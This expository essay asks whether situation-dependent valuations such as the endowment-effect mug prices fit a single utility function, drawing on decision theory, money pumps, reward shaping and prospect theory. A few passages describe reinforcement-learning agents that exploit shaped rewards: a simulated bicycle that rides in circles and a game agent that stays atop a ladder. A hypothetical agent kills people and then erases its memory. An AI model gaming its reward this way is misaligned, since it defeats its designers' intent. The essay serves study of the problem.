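# Reward functions and utility functions: can valuations that depend on the situation be folded into a single utility?

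## Rewards, utilities and valuations that depend on the situation

A utility function assigns one number to each outcome an agent might end up with, giving higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. A reward function assigns numbers to the steps along the way. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use both to describe what an agent values. For many purposes either will do, but the choice matters when the value of a thing depends on the situation of the person valuing it. Suppose someone would pay $3 to get a coffee mug but, once she owns it, would not sell it for less than $7. It is then unclear what number a utility function should assign to her having the mug.

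The prices are close to those in a real experiment described in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991). The experimenters split 77 students at random into three groups. Sellers got a mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices. Buyers said whether they would buy one at each price. Choosers had no mug and picked, at each price, between a mug and the money. The median seller wanted $7.12, the median buyer would pay $2.87, and the median chooser switched from mug to money at $3.12. Each student was in only one group, so the figures compare typical owners with typical non-owners and do not show whether the same person would value the mug differently in another group. Still, random assignment makes it unlikely that the students who liked mugs most all happened to be sellers.

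A gap between buying and selling prices can be consistent with a single utility, because a person who already has the mug is slightly richer than one who has yet to pay for it. A gap between choosers and sellers is harder to explain, because both go home with either the mug or the money and their possessions are otherwise the same. Let w be the money a person already has, and let U be a utility function that depends only on what she holds. If she is indifferent between the mug and $3 as a chooser, but between the mug and $7 as an owner, then U(mug, w) equals both U(no mug, w + 3) and U(no mug, w + 7). Four extra dollars would then be worth nothing to her. Since she prefers more money to less, no utility function of her holdings alone fits both prices.

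### Reward functions and utility functions

A reward function can represent the mug owner's valuations. Armstrong (2018), in *Utility versus Reward function*, considers an agent that alternates between acting and observing. A history h is the sequence of actions and observations up to some point, H is the set of all histories, and a reward function R: H → ℝ assigns a real number to each history. After each step the agent receives a reward that may depend on the whole history so far. Over n steps the total is R(h₁) + R(h₂) + … + R(hₙ), where hᵢ is the history after step i. For the mug owner, R can give +3 at the step where she gets the mug and −7 at the step where she gives it up. It could also give a different number for a mug she had won in a raffle, since the raffle is part of the history.

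A utility function, on the same definitions, is a rule U: W → ℝ, where W is the set of possible worlds. The agent chooses actions that make better worlds more probable, but it never receives any utility. It tries to raise expected utility, which is the average of U over the worlds that might result, weighted by their probabilities.

The contrast between steps and results is less sharp than it looks, because Armstrong's worlds include the agent and the full record of what it observed. A utility function over worlds can therefore depend on anything that a reward function can depend on. Armstrong proves that either kind of function can stand in for the other over a fixed, finite number of steps, but the match is only partial when there is no last step. The mug cannot be given a single number because the chosen domain is too small. A function of holdings can depend only on whether a person has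 the mug and how much money they have. An outcome is whatever the utility function takes as its argument, which may be a bundle of goods, a state of the world at one time, or a whole history, and a claim about "the" utility of a thing is incomplete until the kind of outcome is specified.

Armstrong thinks utility functions are most useful when an agent's designer knows which end states are ideal and has to find a way to reach them, and reward functions are most useful when the designer knows the best local moves but not necessarily the best outcomes. People with mugs seem closer to the second case, because they can readily name a price for getting a mug and a price for giving one up, but would struggle to rank complete states of the world.

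Writers on artificial intelligence often draw a different contrast between reward and utility. They use "reward" for the signal that shapes a system during training and "utility" for the goal the system comes to pursue, which may differ. This contrast concerns whether training instils the goal the trainers intended, which has no bearing on whether one agent's valuations, whatever their origin, fit together into one function.

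A third usage is closer to the mug example. LessWrong's *Utility Functions*, a wiki entry from a forum on rationality and AI, reserves "utility" for rankings that no one could exploit through a sequence of trades to drain the agent of money, and calls anything looser "mere reward". According to the entry, people assess gains and losses separately, and the sum of the two does not predict what they do, so "human reward is not human utility". This agrees with the calculation above if the utilities are those of possessions. Some other utility function might still fit, because the entry does not specify what the outcomes are.

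### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes and delivers

People usually expect a single number because of a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem starts from preferences rather than numbers. The agent compares lotteries, which are gambles that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and the theorem gives the conditions under which those comparisons amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function.

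To compare gambles, we need numbers that show how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as how they rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. One yields outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with equal chances, and the other yields outcomes numbered 0 and 5 with equal chances. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers only record an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10, and the second gamble then has the higher average.

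Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained the distances from four conditions on preferences:

- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A. With completeness, this puts all the lotteries in a single order.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in that order, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
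- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as the gamble that gives A with probability p and otherwise C, whatever C may be.

Some people object to continuity because it implies that a person would accept some tiny risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people take such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is more contested because, under it, an agent can't care how the possible results of a gamble relate to one another, and many people do care.

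Continuity also makes it possible to measure utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff most, Amsterdam least, and Bangkok somewhere in between. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. Bangkok's utility can then be found from the gamble between those two cities that she finds exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, which is also three quarters of the way up.

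The theorem gives a function u that is unique up to scale and zero point. Any other function that satisfies the theorem has the form a·u + b, with a positive. Ratios of differences are the same on every permitted scale, so it is meaningful to say that "getting the mug is as big an improvement as getting $7", but "the mug has utility 7" means nothing on its own. Choosing a different scale or zero point does not reconcile the two prices of the mug, because both prices compare the same step, from no mug to mug, with a step in money, and a change of scale multiplies both steps by the same factor.

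The theorem also does not make utility a measure of how well off a person is. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome complains that economists use "utility" for both a person's good and a function that represents her preferences. The two differ once risk matters. If utility measured good, a sure hour of some worthwhile activity would be as good for a person as an even chance of two hours or none, and Broome finds it quite plausible that the sure hour is better. The mug owner's selling price of $7 is therefore evidence about what she prefers, but it leaves open whether the mug does her more good than it would do a non-owner.

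The four conditions also don't specify what the outcomes are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed a set of outcomes and lotteries over them, and whoever applies their theorem decides whether "a mug" is one item in that set or several.

### Two meanings of "utility"

Economists and philosophers tend to fill that gap differently, and Wolfgang Schwarz (2022), in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks this causes much of their quarrel over expected utility. He says economists want to derive regularities such as the laws of supply and demand. They can do so if people maximise expected utility and assign utility to material goods regardless of whether they already own the goods or how they acquired them. Philosophers mostly want a general theory of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are, given one's information. Their utility function represents everything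 the agent ultimately cares about, which may include politeness, fairness, safety or avoiding regret.

Situation-dependent valuations can be folded into one utility in the philosopher's sense of the word, but not in the economist's. For example, suppose a person values a mug at $3 when she doesn't own it and at $7 when she does. Given a choice between the mug and $5, she takes the money, but once she owns the mug, she won't sell it for $5. In the economist's sense, she has ranked the same two bundles in opposite ways, and no utility function can represent that. In the philosopher's sense, her two choices involve four outcomes: gaining a mug (3), gaining $5 (5), keeping a mug she already owned (0), and giving it up for $5 (−7 + 5 = −2). She picked the better outcome each time, so one function covers both choices.

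Schwarz acknowledges that, on the second answer, any behaviour fits the philosopher's model, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. On its own, then, the model predicts nothing. He does not regard this as a defect, because the model was never meant to predict. The economist's model, by contrast, predicts that choosers and sellers will switch at the same price, and the experiment with the 77 students counts against it.

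Schwarz calls the disagreement "largely verbal". That seems right if the question is only whether some utility function exists. But a utility function can depend on material goods alone, on absolutely everything, or on something in between, and how much it must include to fit a given person's valuations is a matter of fact. If adding "already owned it" to the description of the outcome is enough, the function is nearly as simple as the economist's and still makes predictions. If the description has to include the person's whole past and the wording of the offer, the function can predict very little.

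### Three ways a valuation can depend on the situation

How much one has to add depends on what the valuation is sensitive to, and here it helps to keep three cases apart.

The mildest kind of dependence is on the **state** of the agent or of the world. Lemonade, for example, is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain a requirement in the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, that the desirability of an outcome must not vary with the state of the world in which it occurs. The outcome "I drink lemonade this weekend" violates the requirement, but adding "in hot weather" to its description fixes the problem, unless some other feature also matters, such as whether a friend who loves lemonade shares the drink. Hardly anyone would call a person inconsistent for liking lemonade more in hot weather, and the more detailed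 description accommodates that preference.

Dependence on the **path** goes further, because even a detailed description of the final state can't capture it unless that state preserves a trace of how it came about. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave an example. One world is better than another, but the only way to get from the worse to the better is to kill everyone and replace them with different, happier people. A reward function can penalise this move. A utility function that depends only on the final state gives the better world the same value whether it was there from the start or came about through the killing, so an agent maximising it would make the move. The commenter worried that the agent's memory might be the only difference between the two cases, in which case the agent could do the killing and then erase its memory. Another commenter replied that U could depend on the entire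 history of states instead of on the agent's memory. An agent with that utility function would gain nothing by erasing its memory, because doing so would not change what had happened.

The options a person turned down are also part of the path. Schwarz mentions the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake. If someone removes the largest slice, the guest finds the same slice less attractive, because he would now be taking the biggest one.

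The mug example fits under either heading, depending on when the owner and the chooser are compared. When they choose, they are in different states, because the owner has a mug and the chooser does not. If both take $5 instead of the mug, they end up with the same things and differ only in the path they took. A valuation of changes that depends on the present state thus becomes a valuation of end states that depends on the path.

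The third kind is dependence on the **description**, where the options stay the same and only their presentation changes. Kahneman and colleagues report a study of car insurance that comes close to this. New Jersey's standard policy was cheap and restricted the driver's right to sue, but drivers could pay extra for the full right. Pennsylvania's standard policy was expensive and included the full right, but drivers could give it up for a lower price. When researchers presented one group of people with the New Jersey plan and another with the Pennsylvania plan, 23 percent of the first group bought the full right to sue and 53 percent of the second kept it. The plans differed in more than wording, since a driver who does nothing ends up with a different policy in each state. But drivers in both states were choosing between a policy with the full right to sue and a cheaper one without it, and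 it is hard to believe that the right itself was worth so much more to the second group.

Broome has a general reply to cases where the context of a choice seems to change an option's value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents in its discussion of transitivity. If the context affects how the agent perceives the option, the option's description should include it; if not, the value should stay the same. The first alternative is easy to accept for the lemonade and the killing, because a person could sensibly care about the weather and the deaths. For the insurance, it means treating "the right to sue, kept" and "the right to sue, bought" as different goods. The philosopher's utility function allows this, provided the driver really cares about the difference. If she would be embarrassed to learn that the presentation had influenced her choice, a function that includes it represents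 her choices but not what she cares about.

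## When valuations of changes add up to a utility of states

The mug owner assigns values to changes: +3 to getting the mug and −7 to giving it up. A utility of states would assign one number to having the mug and one to not having it, and the value of a change would be the new state's utility minus the old state's. We can check by arithmetic whether a set of valuations has this form.

### The loop test

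Let r(s, s′) be the value an agent places on moving from state s to state s′, and suppose that every state can be reached from every other through some series of moves. A closed loop is a series of moves that ends where it began. There is a utility U such that r(s, s′) = U(s′) − U(s) for every move if and only if the values sum to zero around every closed loop.

If U exists, the valuations of the changes around any loop must sum to zero. For a loop from A to B to C and back to A, the sum is [U(B) − U(A)] + [U(C) − U(B)] + [U(A) − U(C)]. Each utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The same happens in a loop of any length.

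Zero totals around all closed loops are sufficient, because they let us build U. Pick any state s₀ and set U(s₀) = 0. For every other state s, let U(s) be the total value of the moves along some path from s₀ to s. This is well defined only if all such paths have the same total. To check that they do, take two of them, P and Q, and a path B from s back to s₀. P followed by B is a closed loop, so its total is zero and P's total is minus B's total. The same is true of Q, so P and Q have equal totals. Now take any move from s to s′. A path from s₀ to s followed by this move is a path to s′, so U(s′) = U(s) + r(s, s′), as required. The only arbitrary choice is setting U to zero at s₀.

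The mug example has two states and one loop between them. The valuations around the loop sum to 3 − 7 = −4, so no utility of states fits. Including money in the state doesn't help. If she buys the mug at price p and sells it at the same price, she is back where she started, but she values the two trades at 3 − p and p − 7, which still sum to −4 because the price cancels.

The proof uses a route back from s to s₀. If moves are irreversible, there may be no loops to check even when two routes to the same state have different totals, so one has to compare the routes directly. If each state includes a full record of the past, only one route leads to it and any valuation of moves passes this test, which is why utilities over whole histories can represent so many valuations.

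### Refused trades and money pumps

The mug loop has a negative sum, which protects the owner from exploitation. A trader could profit only by selling her the mug for more than he later pays to buy it back. She pays at most $3 and accepts no less than $7, so he loses at least $4 every round. Safety from exploitation, the LessWrong criterion for a utility, is evidently a weaker condition than the loop test, since the mug prices meet that criterion but fail the test.

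What she loses is trades. At any price between $3 and $7, she keeps whatever she started with.

Now suppose she values getting the mug at +5 and losing it at −2, so the loop sums to +3. A trader offers her the mug for $4, and she accepts because the trade is worth 5 − 4 = +1 to her. He then offers to buy it back for $3, and she accepts again because 3 − 2 = +1. She is back to having no mug, but she has $1 less. If her valuations stay the same, he can repeat this series of trades, called a money pump, until she runs out of money.

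When a finite set of states has no positive loop, a utility can still explain part of each valuation. Let U(s) be the largest total along any path from s₀ to s. Going round a loop can't increase a total, so a largest one exists, and r(s, s′) ≤ U(s′) − U(s) for every move. The agent then values each move at the gain in utility minus any reluctance to make it. For the mug, the difference in utility can be anything from $3 to $7. Her two prices are consistent with the mug being worth $5 to her and her disliking every trade by $2, or with the mug being worth $3 and her disliking only parting with it, by $4.

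### What a money pump proves

Philosophers use money pumps to argue that some preferences are irrational, especially circular ones. In an example from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an academic prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean repeatedly swaps the academic's contract for the one the academic prefers to it, charging $20 each time. After three swaps, the academic has contract A again and has lost $60. The book uses arguments of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory.

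Circular preferences are easier to exploit than mug prices. If the value of swapping A for B is exactly the negative of the value of swapping B for A, then reversing a loop with a negative sum makes the sum positive. Any failure of the loop test therefore gives a trader a loop to exploit. The values of getting and losing the mug don't cancel in this way, so reversing that loop doesn't change its sum.

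One objection is that an agent who can see where the trades lead will refuse the first of them. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* answers with a new pump designed to work on agents who do look ahead. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, raises the related worry that the formal arguments leave out memory. Someone who remembers paying for this round trip might well decline to pay for it again. The post questions only the assumptions of the formal argument and does not say that cyclic preferences are fine.

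A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a loss. The agent with values +5 and −2 ends a round $1 poorer, but by her own valuations the two trades were worth +1 each. If she ultimately cares about what she owns at the end, she has made a mistake that foresight would prevent. If she cares about the sum of the values along the way, foresight gives her no reason to stop, and she resembles someone who pays to play a game she enjoys. The pump therefore shows that such valuations are a bad guide for someone who aims to end up with more, but it can't show that she must have that aim.

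Some philosophers think the fault is in the preferences themselves and exploitation is only a symptom. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses a version of the money-pump argument without any trades over time. A man with circular preferences is offered all three options at once. Whichever he picks, he prefers one of the others, so no choice satisfies him. Levy argues that this version is no improvement, because it faces objections parallel to those against the version with trades.

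Even if Levy is wrong about that, the complaint doesn't apply to the mug owner. At a price of $3.50, the agent with values +5 and −2 always prefers whichever of the mug and the money she doesn't have. The agent with values +3 and −7 is content with whichever she has. Someone might still criticise her for letting her starting point decide, but she has no trouble settling on a choice.

### Potential functions

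Positive loops also cause trouble in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If the only reward comes at a distant goal, the program may take very long to find it, so designers add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen (2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle in his lecture slides. Each move brings a reward of −1, and reaching the goal brings 100. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. One move forwards and one back now bring (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the program earns more reward by going round forever than by reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, where the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

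The remedy is to subtract as much reward for a move away from the goal as one adds for a move towards it. Klassen gives the four positions on the way to the goal the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the difference in value to the reward for each move, so a move forwards adds 3 and a move back subtracts 3. The round trip is then worth −2, the same as before the designer changed the rewards.

A function Φ that assigns values to states in this way is a potential function. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ leaves the best policies unchanged. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its size. The extra terms along the way cancel, so the total from any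 state s onwards changes by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. Since all its options shift by the same amount, their order stays the same.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition (apart from rescaling the reward) may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something about how the environment behaves. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a result of the first kind in 1975, and Ng and colleagues added the partial converse.

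Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, restate all this using vector calculus. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning.) They treat a potential much like height in a landscape, and its gradient gives each move the difference in height, discounted where necessary. A walker's net change in height depends only on where she starts and finishes, and the same holds for the total of gradient rewards over a given number of steps.

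Curl measures how far a reward function departs from this. Jenner and colleagues take two two-step paths with the same start and the same end, and subtract one total from the other. In the mug case, without discounting, getting the mug and giving it up again totals −4 and doing nothing twice totals 0, so the curl is −4. Zero curl everywhere guarantees a potential if any two moves from the same state can lead to a common state one step later. This condition plays the same role as the path back to s₀ in the loop test.

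They also show that any reward function on a finite set of states splits into a gradient and a remainder that has no net flow into or out of any state. With no discounting and equal weight on both moves, the mug prices split into a gradient of +5 and −5 and a remainder of −2 and −2. This picks out the interpretation in which the mug is worth $5 to her and every trade costs her $2. But separating her utility from her reluctance to trade in this way requires someone to choose how to weight the moves. If giving up the mug counts three times as much as getting it, the same method values the mug at $6.

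### When the differences cancel out

Whether a reward function built from a potential amounts to maximising that potential depends on discounting and on whether there is a last state.

| Reward for a move | Setting | Total | What the agent prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | No discounting, last state s_T | Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) | Last states with higher Φ |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Discounting, no last state, bounded Φ | −Φ(s₀) | Nothing in particular |
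| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Discounting, no last state, bounded Φ | −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + …] | High Φ, early and for long |

In the first row, Φ is a utility of final states. Valuations of changes add up in the sense that the rewards sum to this utility.

The second row is the opposite case. Suppose having the mug has potential 5, not having it has potential 0, and γ is 0.9. Getting the mug brings 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Every later step with the mug brings 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and the discounted sum of these losses is −4.5, which cancels the gain. An agent with only these rewards therefore has no reason to want the mug, which is why they are safe to add to another reward. The potential has to be bounded, meaning its size never exceeds some fixed limit, because otherwise the last term might not shrink to zero.

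Without discounting, shaping is harmless only if the agent always ends in the same state. Klassen's slides assume a single final state that the agent eventually reaches under every policy, so Φ(s_T) is a constant. If there were several possible final states with different potentials, the added terms would favour some of them over others.

### The same food at different levels of hunger

The third row of the table describes a model of eating and drinking from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. The model represents an animal's body by quantities such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value, or setpoint. The drive D measures how far these quantities are from their setpoints. The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it reduces the drive, D(before) − D(after).

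In the model, the drive for a single quantity can be the square of the shortfall. Suppose a meal supplies 2 units. An animal that is 6 units short goes from a drive of 36 to a drive of 16, so the meal is worth 20. The same meal is worth 4 to an animal 2 units short, and −4 to an animal already at its setpoint, because it overshoots. The value of the meal depends on the situation, but the drive function is the same throughout. The loop test confirms this, since the hungriest animal gains 20 by eating the meal and loses 20 by burning it off. Setting U = −D gives a single utility of bodily states that covers every case.

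With suitable parameters, the model makes food worth less to an animal that is also very thirsty, consistent with experiments where one need suppresses interest in satisfying another. The model also fits the finding that hungrier rats will do more work for food.

Keramati and Gutkin point out that without discounting, only the first and last bodily states would count, and an animal would be indifferent to a detour that nearly killed it. They show that with discounting, the total reward equals the initial drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives. An animal that maximises reward therefore minimises its deviation from the setpoint over time. The model predicts that an animal offered something that reduces its drive and something that increases it by the same amount will take the helpful one first.

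Loops reappear when the reward is no longer a true difference in drive. In the model, the animal estimates from taste how much a food will help. Saccharin tastes as though it should reduce hunger but contains no calories, so each sip is a one-step loop that brings a positive reward and leaves the body unchanged. Keramati and Gutkin also represent the appeal of very fatty or sugary food by adding a constant bonus T to the reduction in drive. Eating such food and burning it off returns the body to its starting point with a surplus reward of T. The simulated animals eat past the setpoint and stay there. Keramati and Gutkin note that for a quadratic drive, the bonus has the same effect as a higher setpoint. One could therefore keep a single utility by moving the setpoint, but the size of the shift depends on how nourishing the food is, so no one setpoint would work for foods of different kinds.

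Hunger is therefore a poor model for how people value the mug. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a more general drive function might explain why people treat risky gains and risky losses differently. But no drive function of possessions alone could explain the two mug prices, because the changes in any fixed function sum to zero around a loop that returns a person to the same possessions.

### Things valued as means

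A thing's value can also change because it is valued as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the second case, she would value vegetables far less if someone offered her equally healthy ice cream, though her ends would not have changed.

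Reinforcement learning distinguishes the reward of a state, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value, which also includes the rewards expected afterwards. Marklund and colleagues show how badly things can go if a learning system mistakes value for reward. Their example has three states: a common state with reward 0, a means with reward −1, and an end with a large reward M. An agent that tries to move on from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the means it can stay or go on to the end, and from the end it always returns to the common state.

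With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and brings 999, or nearly 10 per step. Now suppose the means gets a reward of M/20 = 50 instead of −1, on the grounds that it is a step in the right direction. An agent that stays there collects 50 per step, while one that keeps going round averages only about 10. So the agent stays, and by the original reward it gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

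This mistake can come from an ordinary method of learning what people want. Suppose people choose between courses of events according to the rewards along the way plus the value of the state where they end, but a program learns from their choices on the assumption that they care only about the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given enough choices between single moves, the reward function it learns is the value function plus a constant. They cite a program trained this way on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which climbed a ladder it needed to climb to get a key and then stayed at the top. Their theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general result to future work.

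Whether the value function is dangerous depends on how it is used. In the slides, Klassen recommends using an estimate of it as a potential, because the reward for each move then already reflects how good the move's consequences are. With a potential, the agent is rewarded only for the change in value, so it gains nothing extra by staying at the means or by leaving and returning. Marklund's agent instead receives the whole value again at every step.

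Suppose someone buys a mug for $3, learns that collectors want it, and then refuses to sell it for less than $7. Her valuations of gaining and losing the mug sum to −4, but buying and then selling it would not form a closed loop, because she has learned something in between. To apply the test fairly, we have to hold her beliefs fixed or count them as part of the state. If her prices still differ when she has learned nothing new about the mug or its uses, the mug's value as a means can't explain the difference.

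## Loss aversion and reference points

The usual explanation for the two mug prices is loss aversion. An owner counts giving up the mug as a loss, a buyer counts getting it as a gain, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Whether something is a gain or a loss depends on the level a person compares it with, called the reference point. If this explanation is right, the situation affects a person's valuations only through the reference point, and including it in the description of the outcome might be enough to give that person one utility function.

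### Prospect theory's value function

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed loss aversion in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose between gambles. Its value function v depends on x, the change from the reference point. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, give it in this form:

v(x) = xᵅ for a gain (x ≥ 0), and v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵝ for a loss (x < 0).

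The exponents α and β lie between 0 and 1, so each further euro matters less than the one before, and λ sets the extra weight on losses. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 values, gaining €100 is worth 58 and losing €100 is worth −129, so the loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as the gain. A person with this function would refuse a coin toss that pays €200 for heads and costs €100 for tails.

The curve bends in opposite directions for gains and losses because people seemed to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. In one of the 1979 experiments, 80 percent of 95 participants preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble to the sure loss.

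Losses can also outweigh gains under an ordinary utility of wealth. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a man with €1,000 whose utility is the square root of his wealth. Gaining €100 raises his utility by 1.54, and losing €100 lowers it by 1.62. His valuations still pass the loop test, because moving from €1,000 to €1,100 adds 1.54 and moving back subtracts 1.54. With prospect theory's numbers, the same round trip sums to 58 − 129 = −71 if his reference point rises to €1,100 after the gain. If his reference point stays at €1,000, giving the €100 back cancels the gain and the sum is zero.

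So the loop breaks because the reference point moves. *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set* (Bleichrodt, 2006) reports a parallel result for gambles. It says Wakker proved in 2005 that reference dependence can explain the commonly observed departures from expected utility only if the reference point shifts between decisions.

### Valuing both levels and changes

Tversky and Kahneman extended the theory in 1991 to choices without risk, such as buying and selling. The simplest version omits the exponents and counts every loss twice. Suppose a mug is worth $5 as a gain. An owner then needs $10 to make up for losing it, while a buyer pays at most $2.50, because each dollar she hands over counts twice. Collins gets these two prices in a similar example in *loss aversion*, a page of notes on behavioural economics.

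This version leaves out the value of simply having a mug. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, add it back. If c is what a person ends up with and r is her reference point, her utility is

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r)).

The first term, consumption utility, is what c is worth to her without any comparison. The second is gain–loss utility. In the version used for shopping, μ multiplies a gain by η and a loss by ηλ, where η is the weight on all comparisons and λ, which is greater than 1, is the extra weight on losses.

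Consumption utility can outweigh loss aversion. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone whose reference level of water is a quart below what she needs to survive. She would be much happier about gaining a quart than unhappy about losing one, however strongly the gain-loss function μ weights losses.

The price gap depends on people comparing each good separately with their reference point. If they compared only total values, selling a $5 mug for $5 would involve no loss. Because they compare mugs with mugs and money with money, the seller feels the loss of the mug and a gain of $5, and the loss weighs more.

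### The mug prices worked out

Let the mug have a consumption utility of 5 and each dollar a consumption utility of 1, with η = 1 and λ = 2. Each person's reference point is what she has at the start. Gaining something then counts for 1 + η = 2 times its consumption utility, and losing something counts for 1 + ηλ = 3 times.

- A buyer gains a mug, worth 5 × 2 = 10, and loses p dollars, worth 3p. She buys if p is at most 10/3, or $3.33.
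- A chooser gains either a mug, worth 10, or p dollars, worth 2p. She is indifferent at $5.
- A seller loses a mug, which costs her 5 × 3 = 15, and gains p dollars, worth 2p. She sells if p is at least $7.50.

If money spent on a purchase doesn't feel like a loss, each dollar the buyer pays counts for 2 instead of 3, and she also pays up to $5.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) reported the mug experiment with 77 students and a repeat with 117 others, in which they left the price tags on the mugs. The table compares the students' median prices with the calculated ones.

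| | Buyer | Chooser | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes only, losses doubled | $2.50 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Kőszegi and Rabin's model, η = 1, λ = 2 | $3.33 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| The same, without loss aversion for money spent | $5.00 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| 77 students | $2.87 | $3.12 | $7.12 |
| 117 students, price tags left on | $2.00 | $3.50 | $7.00 |

The ratios between prices are more informative than the prices themselves, because the $5 is only an assumption. In the full model, the ratio of the seller's price to the chooser's equals the ratio of the chooser's price to the buyer's. Among the 77 students, these ratios were 2.3 and 1.1. Buyers and choosers valued the mug about equally, as they would if paying for it didn't feel like a loss.

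In the second group, by contrast, the factors were 2.0 and 1.75, close to what the full model with loss aversion for money predicts. For a mug worth $3.50 and a λ of 3, that model would give prices of $1.75, $3.50 and $7.00. Kahneman and colleagues described the two sets of results as consistent and concluded that people are reluctant to sell but hardly reluctant to buy, a conclusion that their first experiment supports better than their second.

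Later experiments supported the view that people don't feel a loss when they spend money on purchases. *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion* (Novemsky and Kahneman, 2005) proposes that this is true of any goods given up "as intended". *When Do Losses Loom Larger Than Gains?* (Ariely, Huber and Wertenbroch, 2005) summarises the results. On average, people wanted about twice as much to give up a good as they would pay to get it, and they valued an item the same in a free choice as in a purchase. Ariely and colleagues add that spending money on a mug may still feel like a loss if the person had set that money aside for something else.

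If intentions matter in this way, the reference point depends on what someone plans to do with their possessions as well as on what they own. Two people who each have $20 in their wallets may have different reference points because they have different plans for the money.

### What adding the reference point achieves

With r fixed, u(c|r) is an ordinary utility function of possessions, and the buying and selling prices are the same. If the buyer gets the mug for $3.33 but her reference point remains "no mug and all my money", selling it would give up a gain worth 10, and each dollar she got back would undo a loss worth 3. She would therefore sell for $3.33 too.

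When the reference point r changes, a utility function of the pair (c, r) still covers every case. In the mug example, leaving money aside, having a mug has utility 10 and having none has utility 0 when the reference point is no mug. When the reference point is a mug, those utilities are 5 and −10. Getting a mug therefore raises utility by 10, and losing one lowers it by 15. Getting a mug and then losing it restores the original possessions, but the two changes sum to −5, so no utility function of possessions alone fits them. The pair function does, and it needs only the reference point in addition to possessions.

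It also keeps much of the simplicity of the economist's utility, because we can predict all three prices from m, η and λ, without a separate number for each role.

A person with these preferences is also safe from money pumps if her reference point is always what she currently holds. For each good she gains, gain–loss utility adds η times the increase in consumption utility, and for each good she loses, it subtracts more than η times the decrease. The total value of a trade is therefore at most (1 + η) times the overall change in consumption utility, m. She accepts a trade only if its value is at least zero, so no trade she accepts lowers m. A series of trades that returned her mug but left her with less money would lower m, so she would refuse at least one of them.

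The pair function also compares utilities across reference points, and these comparisons are harder to interpret. For example, it assigns a mug a utility of 10 for someone who didn't have one and 5 for someone who did. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, for any given outcome, a lower reference point makes a person happier. Choices between a mug and money can't confirm this, because the person choosing isn't offered a different reference point.

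### Expectations as reference points

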